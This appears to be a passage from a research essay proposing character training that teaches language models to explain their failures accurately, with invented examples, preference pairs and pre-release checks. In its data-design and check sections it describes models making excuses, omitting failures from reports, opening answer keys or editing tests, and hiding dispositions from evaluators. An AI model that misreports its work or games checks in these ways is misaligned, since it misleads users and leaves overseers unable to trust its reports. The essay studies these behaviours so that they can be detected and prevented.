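There is also a hint that character training can reduce truthfulness. In tests by Maiya and colleagues, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 percent with the *flourishing* persona and to 47.4 percent with the loving one. The scores of Llama and Gemma changed by three points or less with these personas, and the paper reports notable losses of ability only in the malicious persona. The flourishing persona was meant to tell hard truths, so writing honesty into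 a constitution does not guarantee it.

### Defining a healthy failure attribution

Under the definition proposed here, a *healthy failure attribution* names a cause that the evidence supports, describes it as no more lasting or general than the evidence warrants, and leads to a sensible next step. If the evidence doesn't identify a cause, the healthy response is to say so. The table applies this definition to four invented failures.

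| True cause | Evidence | Healthy attribution and next step | Likely error of a model trained only to be hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's mistake | The log shows an edit to the wrong file | "I edited the test settings instead of the live ones. I'll undo that and edit the right file." | Blames confusing file names |
| The environment | A search tool returns nothing, even for a word known to be present | "The search tool isn't working. Someone needs to check it before I continue." | Keeps retrying |
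| A lasting limit | The model failed 20 separate tasks of this kind with working tools | "I rarely transcribe this handwriting correctly. A person should do it." | Promises that the next attempt will go better |
| Unknown | The program stopped without an error message | "I don't know why it stopped. I can run it again with more detailed logging." | Picks a harmless-sounding cause |

The third attribution is internal and stable, so it would score fairly high for pessimism under the scheme adapted from CAVE, but it is still the right thing to tell the user. An explanation can also be too narrow, as when a model calls its twentieth similar failure a slip.

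The definition omits tone because some negative expression may be useful. Jhaveri and colleagues draw on a theory by Carver and Scheier, in which emotions track how quickly a person is moving towards a goal. Frustration indicates that an approach isn't working, and discouragement leads the person to put less effort into goals they are unlikely to reach. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that similar signals could help an agent with limited computing power decide when to persist. They recommend keeping such states within a benign range instead of making models as happy as possible, partly because very positive states might encourage sycophancy.

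A gloomy statement such as "Four approaches have failed and I'm running out of ideas" helps a user decide when to step in, but only if it reflects the model's actual progress. Gemma's frustration didn't reliably indicate progress, because it also rose when users rejected correct answers.

### Proposed traits

The following statements use the first-person form of Maiya and colleagues' constitutions. They are proposals, and no one has trained a model on them:

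1. "When something fails, I look at the evidence before I name a cause. If it doesn't point to one, I say that I don't know."
2. "I describe a mistake by what I did. I call a weakness lasting or general only if separate attempts support that, and then I say so plainly."
3. "I don't take the blame for a fault that lies elsewhere, and I don't blame the user or my tools for a fault of mine, however the user speaks to me."
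4. "After explaining a failure, I say what should happen next, even if that means handing over the work or stopping."

None of the statements mentions calm or confidence. A model could easily learn to express a trait such as "I am patient with myself" without getting better at finding the causes of its failures.

The second and third steps of Open Character Training would also need changes. In the second step, the larger model would be given the traits but not the reason the small model had failed, so it might generate a plausible but false cause. Researchers should therefore give it the verified cause, as Li and colleagues did when they prepared the training data for ReTAS. They also need to make sure that the evidence for that cause is in the small model's own context. If the server log is only in the larger model's context, training will reward the small model for confident guesses.

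In the third step, biographies and letters would mostly train the model to describe itself as good at explaining failures. The study of 25 models that compared self-descriptions with behaviour suggests such descriptions may have little to do with what the model does. It would be better to give the model the record of a failed run and have it write a note for its next session. Researchers could then discard any note that conflicted with the known cause of the failure.

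### One preference pair

In this invented example, a model has merged two customer lists. A check finds 212 customers who appear twice, and the log shows that the model matched customers by name. Some names are spelled differently in the two lists, but both lists include customer numbers.

| Part of the answer | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "The merge failed its check, because 212 customers appear twice." | The same sentence |
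| Attribution | "I matched customers by name, and some names are spelled differently in the two lists." | "I am not reliable with data, and I tend to get this sort of job wrong." |
| Next step | "I'll match them by customer number and run the check again." | The same sentence |

Both answers admit the failure and propose the same repair, so the pair does not reward a model for hiding bad news. The attributions are almost equal in length, which matters because training Gemma 2 to prefer shorter answers also reduced distress in the placebo experiment.

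Direct preference optimisation compares the probabilities of the two whole answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

log π(*y* | *x*) = Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

The report comes first and is identical in both answers, so its terms cancel completely when one answer's sum is subtracted from the other's. Most of the training signal should therefore come from the attribution. The next step's terms do not fully cancel, because the same words follow different sentences and so can have different probabilities. The remaining difference may help by strengthening the link between the specific cause and the repair that follows from it.

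A dataset containing only such pairs would teach the model to prefer small causes whether or not they were correct, so some pairs must reverse the pattern. If separate tests show that the model usually fails at a task, the preferred answer should report this and the rejected one should call the latest failure a slip.

Other pairs are needed to address the objection that a model trained to blame itself less will learn to make excuses. For the merged lists, one excuse would be "Some names are spelled differently in the two lists." This is true, but it omits the model's decision to match by name when customer numbers were available. Judges who check only whether each statement is true would accept this excuse, so they should also check whether the explanation omits anything the model did that it would need to do differently.

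If the persona selection account is right, rewarding excuses might teach a model to play a character who avoids responsibility beyond the training tasks too. Maiya and colleagues found that the malicious persona made models more inclined to be argumentative and less inclined to be remorseful, so a fall in remorse is not enough to show that a model's character has improved.

Tone should vary independently of accuracy. In some pairs, the preferred answer should be correct and exasperated while the rejected one is calm and wrong. Otherwise the model could learn that calm answers are the right ones.

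### Failures with different causes

The training data should contain similar numbers of each of the four types of failure in the earlier table. A model that always blamed itself would then be right only about 25 percent of the time.

Equal numbers are not enough if superficial clues reveal the cause. If every timeout in the data comes from a faulty server, the model can learn to blame the server whenever it sees a timeout. The same error message should have different causes in different examples. "File not found" might mean that the model typed the wrong path, or that nobody uploaded the file. Angry users should also be no more likely than polite ones to be right about who caused the failure.

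Suppose researchers use five kinds of task, the four types of cause, and three kinds of feedback (neutral, hostile and supportive). With 25 examples for each of the 60 combinations, they would have 1,500 examples, which is more than Gemma's preference training used and slightly fewer than its consistency training used. That might not be enough, since identifying causes is probably harder to learn than a change of tone.

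Each type of failure requires a different method of collection:

- *The model's mistakes* should mostly be real ones, which researchers confirm by correcting the suspected mistake and running the task again. Planted errors are easier to produce but may be easier to spot.
- *Environmental failures* can come from disabling a tool, removing a file or supplying a faulty test. Some examples should have a correct answer that the user rejects.
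- *Lasting limits* require repeated, separate attempts. Researchers should measure these limits again after training, or the finished model might announce a weakness it no longer has.
- *Unknown causes* require a record that fits several explanations. Deleting the decisive part of a log is one way to create them, provided that the model can't recover it by running another command.

Many failures, such as the merged lists, have more than one cause, so the labels should allow for several. The data should also include successful runs, because the remorseful Llama apologised when nothing had failed. It should include practice at finding and repairing errors too, since this protected Gemma's ability to correct its work in the narration experiments.

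### Checks before release

A developer could test a trained model against the original on at least five things before releasing it.

| Check | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution accuracy | Failures with known causes, using tasks and tools that were not in the training data | Good results for one type of cause and poor results for another |
| Error repair | The model's own errors, planted errors and correct work | Fewer repairs, or more correct work flagged as wrong |
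| Reporting failure | Tasks that fail without an obvious error, such as a test suite that never ran | A final report that omits the failure |
| Rule-breaking | A chance to open an answer key or edit the tests | More violations after either rejections or neutral replies |
| Stopping | A mixture of solvable and unsolvable tasks | Similar stopping rates on both |

To measure attribution accuracy, raters can score both the cause that the model states and the verified cause from 1 to 7 on each dimension. The error for one failure is

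*e* = stated score − true score.

Evaluation needs both the average of *e*, which shows the direction of any bias, and the average of |*e*|, which shows how large the errors are. Suppose half the failures are entirely the model's fault, with a true internality of 7, and half are entirely external, with a score of 1. A model that always blames itself has errors of 0 and 6, so both averages are 3. A model that assigns blame by tossing a coin is just as inaccurate, with an average |*e*| of 3, but it looks unbiased because its errors in each direction cancel out and its average *e* is 0. Failures with unknown causes need a separate count of how often the model describes the cause as unknown.

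A model's stopping score can be its stopping rate on unsolvable tasks minus its rate on solvable ones. A model that gives up on 60 percent of both scores zero, even if its explanations for stopping sound sensible. The check on reporting should count every failure, including those the model never mentions, because a model could otherwise improve its measured accuracy by explaining only the failures that are easy to explain.

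Developers should set limits for these checks before seeing the results. Jhaveri and colleagues allowed a drop of up to 5 percentage points in error repair, and the joyful character's drop was just over that limit. They tested repair on 600 altered solutions. With a sample that size, a rate near 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points (1.96 × √(0.25/600) ≈ 0.04), so a much smaller test could easily miss a 5-point loss. Testing both models on the same problems makes the comparison more precise.

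Some of these checks should begin partway through a conversation. Jhaveri and colleagues propose starting some tests with a history of success or failure, because a fresh conversation covers only one of the states a model might be in. A developer could also repeat Maiya and colleagues' persistence tests with failures in them, adding an instruction to respond naturally or starting from a distressed reply by the original model. The model should name the same cause under this pressure, even if it words the explanation differently.

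Other kinds of character training need these checks too. Jhaveri and colleagues warn that training a model to avoid risks could inadvertently make it more anxious. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*) announced OpenAI's suite of tests for how well its models follow the Model Spec. Tests that ask a model to explain failures with known causes would be a natural addition to such a suite.

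### Hidden states and trained indicators

A model could pass a check on its explanations while the dispositions behind them stayed the same. Jhaveri and colleagues raise this possibility for welfare-like states. Training these states away might suppress their expression but leave the underlying dispositions in place and make them harder to detect. Their identical-history test is one safeguard against this.

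Another test is to ask the model for its chance of success, as in the proposed experiment on self-blame. If it writes "I misread one file" but gives itself a 10 percent chance on a task it usually completes, it may have learned to give the narrow explanation without learning to expect success.

Xiao and colleagues (2026) object more generally to judging trained models by such indicators, arguing in *AI Welfare Is Bullshit* that measurements of AI welfare have no reliable connection to what they are meant to measure. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. As Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the argument, the same training process produces both the model and its apparent signs of welfare, so ordinary development decisions can create or remove the evidence. A model that lacks an ability will eventually fail at real work, but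 no comparable outside check exposes a wrong welfare score.

Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare, as they define it, exists only to the extent that it helps explain and predict behaviour. If training removes one sign and leaves the model's other dispositions unchanged, there was never a robust state to measure. If all of them change together, training has changed the model's functional welfare. They therefore look for agreement between different measures and for predictions that hold in new settings. They judge that Gemma only partly met each standard.

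The reply makes claims about functional welfare testable, but it does not fully solve the problem. A developer who knew which measures the evaluators used could train on all of them, and agreement among the measures would then be weak evidence for those claims. Successful predictions about behaviour in new settings are harder to fake, because the developer would have to anticipate the settings.

The objection applies less to attribution accuracy, because explanations can be checked against facts that don't depend on how the model was trained, such as whether a server was down. A user who acts on a wrong explanation will also often find that the repair doesn't work. The objection still applies to frustration scores, questionnaires and any judge model whose preferences influenced the training.

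Even a check against an outside standard becomes less reliable if a developer keeps using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions are equally accurate, and each one's measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 percentage points. On average, the best-scoring version will appear about 3.7 points more accurate than it is, because the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The developer should therefore choose a version using one set of failures and test it once on another, preferably a set that an outside evaluator has built and kept private.
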